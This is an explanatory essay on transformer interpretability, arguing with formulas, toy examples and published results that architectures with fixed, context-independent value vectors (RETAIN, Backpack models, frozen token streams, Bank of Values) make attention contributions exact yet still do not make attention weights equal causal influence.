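# Why separating the value stream does not make attention weights equal causal influence

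## Attention weights and the hope of reading them as influence

Transformers, the type of neural network behind current large language models, use attention to carry information from one part of a text to another. For each position in the text, the network computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. They set the proportions in which that position draws on the positions available to it. The weights are easy to extract and draw as a heat map over the words, and many researchers have read them as a record of which words influenced which.

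Attention weights in an ordinary transformer are hard to read as influence because, after the first layer, the vector that attention picks up at a word's position is a blend of the word and its surroundings. Some recent designs prevent this by making attention always pass on a fixed vector that depends only on the token at that position. This makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each token added to attention's weighted sum, given the weights that occurred. The weights still do not equal causal influence, which is the change in the output that would follow if the token were different or absent. The network computes the weights from blended vectors, so a token can also affect the output by changing the weights on other tokens.

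### What a transformer computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with embeddings of 512 numbers. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the network also needs information about word order. The 2017 design supplies this by adding a vector for the token's position to its embedding.

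The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The feed-forward network multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another learned matrix. It can transform whatever attention has brought in, not necessarily in proportion to the amount brought in.

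Neither part overwrites what was there before. Each adds its result to the vector at that position, which therefore serves as a running state:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call this running state the residual stream, a perspective they take from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts out as the embedding and accumulates additions from every layer. After the last layer the model converts the final state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. (Transformers also rescale the vectors along the way, a step that the formulas below leave out.)

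### The attention formula

Suppose that position i is reading from positions j. The output of attention at position i is a weighted sum:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value, the vector that position j hands over when another position attends to it, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, the share that position i gives to position j. The weights come from a comparison between two further vectors. The reading position has a query, qᵢ, and each position it can read from has a key, kⱼ. Their dot product, divided by the square root of their length d, is the score:

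sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The score is high when the query and key point in similar directions. We can think of the query as a description of what would be relevant at position i, the key as the label used to find position j, and the value as the content behind that label. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division by √d because they suspected that the dot products of long vectors grow large enough to slow training.

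A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The denominator sums over all the positions that position i can read from, so the weights add up to 1. Raising one score therefore lowers the weights on all the other positions.

A layer runs several such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The 2017 design has eight heads per layer and six layers in the part that processes the input, so there are 48 attention weights for any pair of positions. Giving a single figure for the attention from one word to another therefore requires choosing a head or taking an average.

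### From a weight to a sentence about influence

In a hypothetical example, a classifier reads the review "Dull film." and decides whether it is negative. The tokens are "dull", "film" and the full stop. The verdict comes from the full stop's position, through a single attention head whose scores for the three tokens are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the attention weights are about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

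A reader could naturally conclude that "dull" influenced the output by 70%, because the weights add up to 100% and the largest is on the word a person would have picked.

Even within this single sum, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose each value is one number that measures the push towards the verdict "negative", and the three values are 3, −2 and 1. The output is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) + 0.1 × 1 = 1.8. "Dull" contributed 2.1, more than the whole total, because "film" contributed −0.4. Ferrando and colleagues make the general point that attention weights alone leave out the magnitude of the vectors they multiply. Looking at weight times value instead of weight fixes this. The harder problems concern where the values and the weights come from.

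Researchers hoped to read influence from attention weights before the transformer existed. A 2016 paper, quoted in Jain and Wallace (2019), *Attention is not Explanation*, already recommended attention as an important way to explain how neural models work. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of attention, and pointed to heads whose weights seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. Jain and Wallace challenged this hope in 2019. They found that in text classifiers built on recurrent networks, which process words in sequence, the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights often produced almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention counts as explanation depends on how the term is defined, that weights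 can offer one explanation without being the only one, and that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately from the trained components that produce them.

### Two sources of mixing

In an ordinary transformer, queries, keys and values all come from the same place. If xⱼ is the running state at position j when a layer begins, then

qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q,  kⱼ = xⱼ W_K,  vⱼ = xⱼ W_V

where the three W are learned matrices. Vaswani and colleagues set up self-attention in this way, and *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) still gives the same equations as the standard notation for a language model.

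In the first layer, the running state is just the embedding, so the value at "dull" comes only from the word "dull" and its position. By the second layer, the state at "film" contains its own embedding plus what attention added from "dull" in the first layer. A weight of 0.2 on that position therefore applies to a mixture that comes partly from "dull". Heat maps usually label the position with its original word, so the entire mixture appears to come from "film".

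In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how far this mixing goes. They ran 408 examples through BERT, a twelve-layer transformer, and calculated how strongly each running state responds to small changes in each input embedding. The token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of this response after the first layer, 14.4% at the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, about 30% of positions responded more strongly to another token than to their own. These figures measure sensitivity to small changes rather than content. Using a learned linear map and a search for the nearest embedding, Brunner and colleagues could still recover 93% of the input tokens from the last layer's states, so a state can remain recognisable as "film" even when it responds mostly to changes in other words.

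The queries and keys are mixtures for the same reason, which affects how much weight each position receives rather than the content it passes on. In the second layer, the key at "film" may carry traces of "dull", and so may the query at the full stop. Replacing "dull" with "great" may therefore change the weight on "film", even though "film" is still the same word in the same place, so the weight of 0.2 on "film" depends partly on "dull".

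Fixing the values removes mixing only from the values. For example, *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) describes a version of its model whose values always come from the original embeddings. Its equations still compute queries and keys from the sum of those embeddings and everything the layers have added since, yet Kerce and Fox write that the model's attention patterns "directly reveal which source tokens influence each position".

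Jain and Wallace's experiments provide some evidence that mixing matters. They trained both recurrent classifiers and a context-free version, in which the vector for each word depends on that word alone. On posts about baseball, the average rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient measure of importance (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.07 with the recurrent network and 0.79 with the context-free version. On negative film reviews, the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.67. Part of this gain is built into the method, because Jain and Wallace held the weights constant when they computed the gradients, and without context a word can then reach the output only in proportion to its weight. But the weights also agreed better with a test that deletes each word and reruns the model, by about 0.375 on average. The context-free version removed mixing from the keys as well as the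 values, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fixing the values.

### Three questions about a token

A person who asks how much "dull" influenced the verdict may have any of three questions in mind.

One question is how much the token added to the sum the model computed. The answer is the token's attention weight multiplied by its value. "Dull" had a weight of 0.7 and a value of 3, so it contributed 2.1. This calculation treats the weights as given and doesn't require running the model again.

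Another question is what would have happened if the token had been different. We can test this by replacing "dull" with "great", running the whole model again, and comparing the outputs. The new word has a different key as well as a different value, and in a model with several layers it also changes the states from which later queries and keys are computed, so all three weights may change.

The last is what would have happened without the token "dull", which again requires rerunning the model, this time with the token removed. Softmax then distributes the full weight of 1 over the two remaining tokens, so the output will not necessarily fall by exactly 2.1.

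The literature uses "influence" for all of these, and sometimes for the weights themselves. Brunner and colleagues introduce the attention matrix as determining how much each vector should influence the next state at a position. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, say that tokens influence a model when removing them would substantially affect what it generates. They report that, by this standard, averaging attention weights over all heads works well for some models and very poorly for others. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish sensitivity, how much the output changes when the input changes, from saliency, the effect a given word had on a given prediction. They also point out that attention weights describe a single point in the computation, whereas the usual question is about the whole path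 from input to output.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why language models sometimes produce a word after an instruction not to, shows how far apart the answers might be. At the moment of decision, the words "Do not" received an average attention weight of 0.006, both when the model obeyed and when it failed. The forbidden word inside the instruction received 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. Removing "Do not" would reverse the meaning of the instruction, despite the small weight on those words. The experiment did not delete them, so it is unknown how much the output would have changed. The weights could not have shown this either, because they come from a run in which "Do not" was present, while a question about replacement or removal concerns a run that never took place. Any claim that attention weights reveal influence therefore has to specify which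 of the three questions it is meant to answer.

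## Four designs that fix the values

In an ordinary transformer, values become mixtures of information from different tokens because attention writes its output to the same running state that the next layer uses to compute its values. Several research groups have prevented this by using fixed values, so that "film" has the same value vector in every text.

Three of the four designs came from researchers who wanted models that people can interpret, and the fourth from researchers who wanted better and more efficient language models. In all four, a network that takes the context as input still sets the weights.

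### Medical visits weighted by recurrent networks

The earliest design, *RETAIN* (2016), predates the transformer. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues designed it to predict heart failure from patients' medical records. Recurrent networks did this well, but it was hard to tell what their predictions were based on.

The units here are visits to a doctor instead of words. Each visit is a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, which the model represents as a vector xⱼ with a 1 for every code on the list and a 0 for every other code. A learned matrix turns this into the value:

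vⱼ = W xⱼ

This amounts to adding up one fixed vector per code, so the value of a visit depends only on the codes in that visit.

The weights come from two recurrent networks, which go through the visits backwards, from the latest to the earliest. One of them produces a state at each visit. The model computes a single score from that state, and softmax turns the scores of all the visits into attention weights aⱼ. There are no separate queries and keys, but the scores are contextual all the same, because the state at visit j summarises that visit and all the later ones. The other network produces a list of numbers βⱼ between −1 and 1, with one number for each coordinate of the value. The model then adds everything up and makes its prediction directly from the sum:

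c = Σⱼ aⱼ (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ)

prediction = softmax(W_out c + b)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. W_out and b are learned, and no further layer comes between the sum and the prediction.

In RETAIN, the vector vⱼ is fixed, but the sum receives βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ, and βⱼ can shrink any coordinate of vⱼ or reverse its sign, depending on later visits. Two patients could each have a visit with identical codes and the same weight aⱼ, and the visit could still push their predictions in different directions. Choi and colleagues account for this by calculating a code's contribution from a, β and the embedding together, with a and β held at the values that occurred. They note that a alone shows which visit was influential but not why.

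They also say the design gives much of the responsibility for the prediction to the process that generates the weights. In one demonstration, the model put a patient's risk of heart failure at 24.7%. When Choi and colleagues fed in the same visits in reverse order, the predicted risk fell to 9.0%. Reversing the order changes none of the values, so the whole difference must have come through a and β. The dates of the visits can also enter the model through a and β. Accuracy rose slightly when Choi and colleagues gave the dates to the two recurrent networks but left them out of the values.

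RETAIN's design caused almost no loss of accuracy. The data covered 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. RETAIN reached 0.8705 and an ordinary two-layer recurrent network reached 0.8706. Logistic regression on counts of the codes, which is easy to interpret but ignores the order of events, reached 0.79. RETAIN needed about 30 passes through the training data, compared with about 10 for the recurrent network.

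### Sixteen fixed vectors for every word

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, divided the work in a similar way for a model that predicts the next word. One vector per word turned out to be too few, so a Backpack gives each word several, called sense vectors. The model takes the word's embedding and puts it through a feed-forward network that sees no other word:

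C(x)₁, …, C(x)ₖ = FF(embedding of x)

Most of the experiments use k = 16. The senses do not match dictionary definitions. For "science", one sense vector favours "fiction" as a continuation and another favours "settled".

The weights come from a complete transformer, which runs over the text in the ordinary way, with mixed values in its own layers. It produces a state hᵢ at every position. One last attention step then computes queries and keys from these states, separately for each sense ℓ, and uses the resulting weights to add up the sense vectors:

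oᵢ = Σⱼ Σ_ℓ a(ℓ)ᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)_ℓ

logitsᵢ = E oᵢ

The logits are the scores of every vocabulary word before a final softmax turns them into probabilities, and E is a learned matrix. The weights for each sense add up to 1 over the positions. With 16 senses, a position therefore assigns a total weight of 16, and each word gets 16 weights instead of one.

The states hᵢ affect the prediction only through the weights, so whatever the transformer computes about the text, such as who did what or whether a sentence is ironic, can affect the next word only by changing the proportions in which the model adds up fixed vectors. Hewitt and colleagues state that the weights are a Backpack's only means of expressing relationships between words. Sun and Hewitt (2023) similarly write in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* that context determines only the importance of a sense vector's meaning, which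 depends on the word alone.

Hewitt and colleagues report that people often ask them how a sum of fixed vectors could handle negation. They answer that the network that computes the weights can recognise the negation and adjust the weights accordingly, provided that the words so far have suitable sense vectors. If a Backpack does handle "not good" in this way, part of the effect of "not" lies in the weights on the senses of "good", and someone reading the weights would find it listed under "good".

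Hewitt and colleagues do not consider Backpacks inherently interpretable, and they believe no architecture is. The mechanism does guarantee that a sense vector pushes the logits in the same direction in every context, and that only the size of the push varies. This lets them edit a word's sense vectors once and have the edit apply everywhere.

The Backpack design makes the model larger. The main Backpack has 170 million parameters, or learned numbers, with 124 million in the transformer that computes the weights and nearly all the rest in the sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues compared it with an ordinary transformer of 124 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The Backpack scored 20.1 and the transformer 20.2. Results on other tests were mixed. The Backpack was better at predicting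 the last word of a passage when that word depends on much earlier text (37.5% against 34.9%), but worse at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences (76.3% against 81.9%). In Chinese, Sun and Hewitt found a perplexity of 9.18 for a Backpack with 134 million parameters and 8.87 for a transformer with 104 million.

In a smaller Backpack with a shorter training run, perplexity fell from 38.6 with one sense vector per word to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. Using a single fixed vector per word, added up once at the end, is evidently a severe restriction.

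Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, compared a Backpack and a transformer with the same number of parameters, about 70 million each. The Backpack had a perplexity of 24.60 and the transformer 21.09. They attribute most of the gap to depth, because the sense vectors use parameters that would otherwise go to six more layers. A transformer cut down to the Backpack's eight layers scored 23.38, still 1.2 points better than the Backpack, whereas Hewitt and colleagues had found no disadvantage for Backpacks. Shorter training may be part of the reason. Skianis and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps and Hewitt and colleagues for 100,000, and Hewitt and colleagues had noticed that Backpacks take longer to converge.

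Skianis and colleagues also changed the weights. Their version computes two sets of softmax weights for each sense, multiplies one by a learned number λ, and subtracts it from the other. A weight can then be negative, so the model can subtract a sense instead of only ignoring it. In a sentence about finance, for example, the river sense of "bank" received a weight of −0.50. Perplexity fell from 24.60 to 23.52. The weights for a sense now add up to 1 − λ, so they are no longer shares of a whole. Skianis and colleagues nevertheless make a stronger claim for their weights than Hewitt and colleagues did, writing that in a Backpack, unlike in ordinary attention, "a weight is a contribution". Strictly, the contribution is the weight multiplied by a fixed vector. Both sets of weights are also still computed by a transformer that has read the whole preceding text.

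### A token stream that no layer writes to

Kerce and Fox use fixed values in every layer of the model, whereas a Backpack uses them in a single step at the end. Their design, described in two papers in March 2026, splits the running state at each position into a token stream tᵢ, which starts as the token's embedding, and a context stream cᵢ, which starts as zero. The model stores the two streams separately.

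In the version with a frozen token stream, no layer writes to tᵢ. Each layer computes its queries and keys from the sum of the two streams and takes its values from the token stream alone:

qᵢ = norm(tᵢ + cᵢ) W_Q,  kⱼ = norm(tⱼ + cⱼ) W_K,  vⱼ = tⱼ

Here norm is a rescaling step. The scores and the softmax are the usual ones. The layer then makes two additions, both of them to the context stream (the arrow means that the new value replaces the old one):

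cᵢ ← cᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ tⱼ

cᵢ ← cᵢ + FFN(tᵢ + cᵢ)

The first line is the output of attention, and the second is the output of the feed-forward network, which also reads both streams. After the last layer, the model adds the two streams and computes its prediction from the sum. The stream is "frozen" only during a run of the model, and training still adjusts the embedding table that fills it.

These equations follow Kerce and Fox (2026), *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, where attention passes on the raw embeddings. The models in that paper have embeddings of 384 numbers and six heads, so each head copies its own block of 64 numbers. In the other paper, *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox first rescale the values and multiply them by a learned matrix, which may mix the blocks of different heads, but the result still depends on the token alone.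 It is unclear whether the frozen stream also carries word order. The equations fill it with token embeddings only, but according to the accompanying text it carries word order too. If it does, a value depends on the token and its position in the text, but still not on the neighbouring words.

The default mode in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* is easy to confuse with the frozen one, because it has the same two streams and also takes its values from the token stream. The difference is in where attention writes:

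tᵢ ← tᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

cᵢ ← cᵢ + FFN(tᵢ + cᵢ)

Attention now adds its output to the token stream, so the next layer takes its values from a stream that no longer holds only tokens.

Suppose that in the review "Dull film.", "film" gives a weight of 0.4 to "dull" and 0.6 to itself in the first layer, and that the values are the contents of the token stream. In the default mode, the token stream at "film" becomes 1.6 times the embedding of "film" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "dull". If the full stop gives "film" a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, it picks up 0.8 of "film" and 0.2 of "dull", but a heat map would attribute all of it to "film". In the frozen mode, the full stop picks up 0.5 of "film" and none of "dull".

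In the frozen model, the 0.4 of "dull" is still in the context stream at "film", where it helps to form the second-layer key. It can therefore change how much weight the full stop gives to "film", but attention cannot carry it to the full stop as content.

Kerce and Fox recommend the frozen mode for maximum interpretability. They argue that attention patterns directly reveal influence in this mode because it works "without mixing of learned representations". This description is correct for the values but not for the weights, because the queries and keys also read the context stream. Later in the paper, they write more cautiously that understanding why the model selects certain tokens and what the feed-forward networks do with them takes further analysis, but they still assume that the patterns show which tokens influence the prediction.

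Both papers measure the effect on performance with validation loss, an average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability in unseen text. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox trained models of under 30 million parameters on teaching material for schoolchildren. The loss was 2.58 with an ordinary single stream, 2.67 in the default mode and 2.66 with the frozen stream, so freezing the token stream adds no further loss once the streams are separate. In the paper on stream independence, which used simple children's stories, the loss was 1.8114 for the standard transformer and 1.8399 with the frozen stream. Compared with the standard models, the frozen stream raised the loss by 3.1% in the first paper and 1.6% in the second. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity rose by about 8% and 3%.

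The second comparison slightly overstates how much freezing hurts performance, because the frozen model had 21.2 million parameters and the standard one 22.2 million. Most of the experiments in that paper use a more restricted model, the Late Fusion Architecture, which also keeps the attention heads separate from one another. Its loss was 1.9063, which rose to 2.1019 when Kerce and Fox split up the feed-forward networks in the same way. These two models are smaller, at 18.5 and 13.4 million parameters, so part of the increase may reflect their size. Kerce and Fox say that models this small cannot show whether the approach would work with billions of parameters.

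### Values looked up in the last third of the layers

The largest models with fixed values come from work unrelated to interpretation. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the values in a transformer's later layers mostly do not need context.

They began with a 12-layer model of 135 million parameters and measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of new text. With ordinary values, the loss was 0.854. They then changed the last four layers so that each computed its values from the original token embedding, using its own learned matrix and a learned scaling factor. The loss fell to 0.845. Adding the ordinary contextual values back did not reduce it further. When the proportions of the two were learned during training, the contextual share fell close to zero in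 several layers.

This works only in the later layers. He and colleagues also tested an older design in which all 12 layers use the first layer's values, and the loss rose to 0.872. They cannot fully explain why the early layers need contextual values and the later ones do not.

Since a fixed value is the same every time a token occurs, the model can store it instead of computing it. He and colleagues call the resulting design Bank of Values. Each layer in the last third of the model has a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. If the token at position j has the number n, its value is

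vⱼ = γ · table[n]

where γ is the scaling factor of that layer. Queries and keys come from the ordinary running state, and attention adds its output to that state as usual. The first two thirds of the layers are those of a standard transformer.

A Bank of Values is attractive in practice because it can save memory. A language model generating text normally keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. With a Bank of Values, the later layers need to keep only the keys and the token numbers. The tables also take up memory, so the saving starts only when the text has more tokens than the vocabulary, which had 32,768 in these experiments.

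The improvement held in a larger model with 780 million parameters and 24 layers. After training on 100 billion tokens, the model with a Bank of Values had a loss of 0.663, compared with 0.671 for ordinary attention, and an average score of 0.351 on 21 benchmarks, compared with 0.334. He and colleagues matched the models by training tokens or computation, but not by the amount of stored information. Eight tables of 32,768 rows and 1,536 columns hold about 400 million numbers, and this extra capacity may account for some of the gain.

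Another of their results, from a shorter run with equal computation, helps separate the effect of fixing the values from the effect of adding the tables. Ordinary attention had a loss of 0.722 and the Bank of Values 0.714. A version without tables, which computed fixed values from the token embeddings, had a loss of 0.719 and nearly the same average benchmark score as ordinary attention (0.259 against 0.260). Fixing the values in the later layers therefore seems to do no harm, and more than half of the improvement in loss came with the tables.

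Fixing the values in every layer raised the loss by fairly similar amounts across experiments. Using the first layer's values throughout the model raised it by 2.1% in He and colleagues' small model and 2.6% in their large one, while Kerce and Fox found increases of 1.6% and 3.1% with a frozen token stream. When only the last third of the layers used fixed values, the loss fell by about 1%. This design is less useful for tracing tokens, though, because the earlier layers still pass on mixtures, which remain in the running state from which the model computes its prediction.

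Nor do researchers who are after quality have any reason to keep the values purely fixed. Kang (2026), in *Memory Attention*, also gives each layer a table of token vectors, but adds the key to the looked-up vector:

vⱼ = kⱼ + table[n]

The key is computed from the running state, so the value again depends on context and only one of its two parts is fixed. In a 24-layer model, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 31.55 to 28.64, while the parameter count rose from 373 million to 1,135 million. Kang notes that the experiments cannot separate the effect of the new structure from that of the additional parameters.

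The table below shows what each of the four designs fixes and what still depends on context. It also includes the two-stream model's default mode, because that mode fixes the values only in the first layer.

| Design | What is fixed | What stays contextual | Where the attention output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | The vector for each visit, before β multiplies it | The weight of each visit and the multipliers β, both from recurrent networks | Directly to the prediction |
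| Backpack | The sense vectors of each word | The weights on the senses, from a full transformer with ordinary mixed values | Directly to the logits |
| Frozen token stream | The values in every layer | Queries and keys, from token stream plus context stream; the feed-forward output | The context stream |
| Two streams, default mode | The values in the first layer only | Queries, keys and feed-forward output; the values from the second layer on | The token stream |
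| Bank of Values | The values in the last third of the layers | Queries and keys in all layers; the values in the first two thirds | The ordinary running state |

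## What fixed values make exact

In every transformer, the output of attention at position i is the sum of the contributions aᵢⱼvⱼ from all positions j. When vⱼ mixes information from several tokens, this sum doesn't identify which tokens each position's contribution came from. If vⱼ depends only on the token at position j, the position's contribution is also that token's contribution.

The contribution is exact at the point where attention adds up the values. How much we can learn from it about the prediction depends on what the model does with the sum afterwards.

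### In a Backpack, the contribution reaches the logits

A Backpack multiplies the sum by the matrix E to get the logits, and nothing else comes in between. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so

logitsᵢ = Σⱼ Σ_ℓ a(ℓ)ᵢⱼ E C(xⱼ)_ℓ

Each E C(xⱼ)_ℓ is a list with one score for every word in the vocabulary. This list is the fixed contribution to the logits that Hewitt and colleagues describe, and the weight only scales it.

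Suppose one sense of "bank" has a score of 5 for the next word "loan" and receives a weight of 0.3, while another has a score of −1 and receives a weight of 0.2. Together, these two senses contribute 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 to the logit of "loan". Adding up the contributions from every sense of every word in the text gives exactly the model's logit for "loan".

The final softmax is not linear, so the probabilities do not split up this way. With only two candidate words, adding 1 to one word's logit raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. Ratios of probabilities are easier to handle, because the logarithm of the ratio between two candidates' probabilities is the difference between their logits. An input word that contributes 0.69 to this difference doubles the ratio, whatever the other input words contribute.

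### In a frozen-token-stream model, part of the prediction is left over

With a frozen token stream, the state from which the model makes its prediction has three components:

final state = tᵢ + Σ (over layers) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ tⱼ + Σ (over layers) feed-forward output

The formula is for the version by Kerce and Fox in which attention passes on raw embeddings, with separate weights for each head's block.

The middle component is exact. Because tⱼ is the same in every layer, we can also add up the weights that a token receives from one head position across all layers. Brunner and colleagues criticise this kind of addition in ordinary transformers, where the same position may hold a different mixture in each layer, but their objection does not apply when the token stream is frozen. The first component, tᵢ, is the reading position's own token. It reaches the final state without passing through attention,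 so a heat map of the weights leaves it out.

We cannot divide the feed-forward output among the tokens in the same way. Suppose a unit adds two inputs and outputs the amount by which their sum exceeds 1. The output is 1 if "not" and "good" each supply an input of 1, but 0 if only one of them does. The output depends on both words together, and the attention weights provide no rule for splitting it between them.

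One of Kerce and Fox's experiments suggests that the feed-forward output matters, although it used the default mode. In that mode, the context stream contains only feed-forward output. Setting this stream to zero in a trained model raised validation loss from 2.85 to 3.12, a perplexity increase of about 31% if the loss uses natural logarithms. Some of the increase may come from changed attention weights, because the queries and keys also read the context stream.

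The model also normalises the final state before computing the logits. It subtracts the mean of the numbers in the state, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned scaling factors. Only the division causes difficulty, because the standard deviation depends on the whole state, including the feed-forward output. A contribution that would add 1.2 to a logit adds 0.6 if the standard deviation is 2, and 0.4 if it is 3. Dividing every contribution by the same number keeps their proportions the same, so we can still compare two tokens' contributions through attention. To express those contributions in logits, we have to use the standard deviation from the actual run.

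A Bank of Values has the same limits, and its contributions are exact for tokens only in the last third of the layers.

### RETAIN's formula and its condition

The contribution that Choi and colleagues calculate for each medical code in RETAIN has an explicit formula. If eₖ is the embedding of code k, and xⱼₖ is 1 when the code appears in visit j and 0 when it does not, then the code's contribution to the prediction is

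contribution = aⱼ W_out (βⱼ ⊙ eₖ) xⱼₖ

The contributions of all the codes in all the visits, plus the constant b, add up to the model's output before the final softmax.

Choi and colleagues interpret this number on the condition that a and β stay fixed. In practice, a and β would change with the codes, because both recurrent networks take the codes as input. Deleting a diagnosis from a patient's record and rerunning the model could therefore change the prediction by more or less than that diagnosis's contribution.

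In *Interpreting Deep Glucose Predictive Models for Diabetic People Using RETAIN*, De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020) used a version of RETAIN to predict blood glucose 30 minutes ahead for five patients with type 2 diabetes, from three hours of glucose readings, insulin doses and carbohydrate intake. The output is a single number, so there is no softmax, and the inputs' contributions plus a constant equal the predicted value.

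Even here, a contribution is relative to a baseline. De Bois and colleagues rescaled each patient's inputs to have an average of zero. A glucose reading exactly at the patient's average therefore contributes nothing, however large its weight, because the formula multiplies that weight by an input of zero.

De Bois and colleagues found that the contributions of insulin and carbohydrates were close to zero after 30 minutes and those of glucose after 60. They concluded that histories longer than an hour were not useful and that shortening them should improve the model. The formula does not establish this, because the older readings also feed the networks that compute a and β. They did not report testing the conclusion by training a model on a shorter history.

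### A large weight can mean a small contribution

In Choi and colleagues' formula, a visit's contribution to a prediction depends on β, the embeddings and W_out as well as aⱼ. The formula therefore does not support their claim that one can find the visits that contribute by looking for the largest aⱼ. The same problem arises in every design with fixed values, because different tokens have values with different lengths and directions.

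Suppose a classifier reads "Plot drags." and gives attention weights of 0.6 to "plot", 0.2 to "drags" and 0.2 to the full stop. Each token's value is a pair of numbers, and the logit for "negative" is the attention-weighted sum of the first number in each pair.

| | "plot" | "drags" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Value | (0.5, 1.2) | (2.4, 1.0) |
| Length of the value | 1.3 | 2.6 |
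| Weight × length | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Contribution to the logit for "negative" | 0.30 | 0.48 |

"Plot" has three times the weight of "drags" but contributes less to the logit. Taking the lengths of the values into account narrows the gap, but the order reverses only when we also include direction, because most of the value of "plot" lies in the second coordinate, which this logit does not use. If another logit used the second coordinate, "plot" would contribute 0.72 to it and "drags" only 0.20. Contributions are therefore always specific to an output, and a single heat map cannot represent the contributions to all outputs.

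The lengths of values vary considerably in trained models. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured them in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the lengths typically differed from their average by about 22%. They were also related to the weights. The separator token, which marks the end of a passage in BERT's input, received very large weights in many heads, but its values were short, so it added little to the sums. The rank correlation between its weights and lengths was −0.69.

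Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words tended to have shorter value vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its value vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. So BERT reduced the contribution of common words through the values, which a heat map of attention weights would not show. BERT's values depend on context, but a model with fixed values could do the same by giving common words short vectors.

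Direction matters too. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, split each contribution into three factors:

contribution = weight × (length of value / length of output) × cosine of the angle between value and output

Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure each token's contribution along the direction of the attention layer's whole output, whereas the example above uses a single logit. The contributions add up to 1, and a token that points against the output has a negative one. In the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, the weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contributions. This figure is low largely because the first token in the text gets a lot of attention but contributes little. Without that token, the weight explained 44.9%, weight and length together 57.9%, and weight and direction together 83.4%. These percentages come from a model with mixed values, and Cunningham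 and Muça Cirone did not test any fixed-value design. But weight, length and direction are present in any weighted sum of vectors, so fixing the values does not make the weight a substitute for the contribution.

### Different weights can give the same output

Fixed values also create an ambiguity that ordinary transformers mostly avoid. If a word occurs twice and its value carries no information about position, both occurrences have the same value v. Their joint contribution is

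a₁v + a₂v = (a₁ + a₂)v

When two occurrences of a word have the same fixed value, only the sum of their attention weights affects the output. In "a dull, dull film", weights of 0.5 and 0.1 on the two occurrences of "dull" give the same output as 0.1 and 0.5, although a heat map would highlight a different occurrence in each case. In an ordinary transformer, the two occurrences usually have different values after the first layer because their surroundings differ.

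This applies to each sense in a Backpack separately, because the sense vectors depend only on the word. It applies to the frozen token stream only if that stream carries no information about word order, and it is unclear whether it does. In RETAIN, two visits with identical codes may not be interchangeable, because their multipliers βⱼ can differ.

Even without repeated words, an attention head's output may not determine its weights. Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if we can work them out uniquely from the head's output. They showed that this is generally impossible for long texts.

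The review "Dull film." from the beginning is enough to show why. Its values were 3, −2 and 1, and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gave an output of 1.8. Weights of 0.46, 0.04 and 0.50 also add up to 1 and also give 1.8:

0.46 × 3 + 0.04 × (−2) + 0.50 × 1 = 1.8

Now the full stop has the largest weight, and the contribution of "dull" has fallen from 2.1 to 1.38. Everything the model computes from this output stays the same.

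Brunner and colleagues argue in general terms by counting unknowns and equations. A text of n tokens has n weights for each reading position. If each value consists of d numbers, keeping the output unchanged imposes at most d conditions on any change to the weights, and keeping their sum at 1 adds another. If n is greater than d + 1, there are more weights than conditions, so some change to the weights has no effect on the output. The set of such changes is called a null space. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change in either direction keeps them positive, as required.

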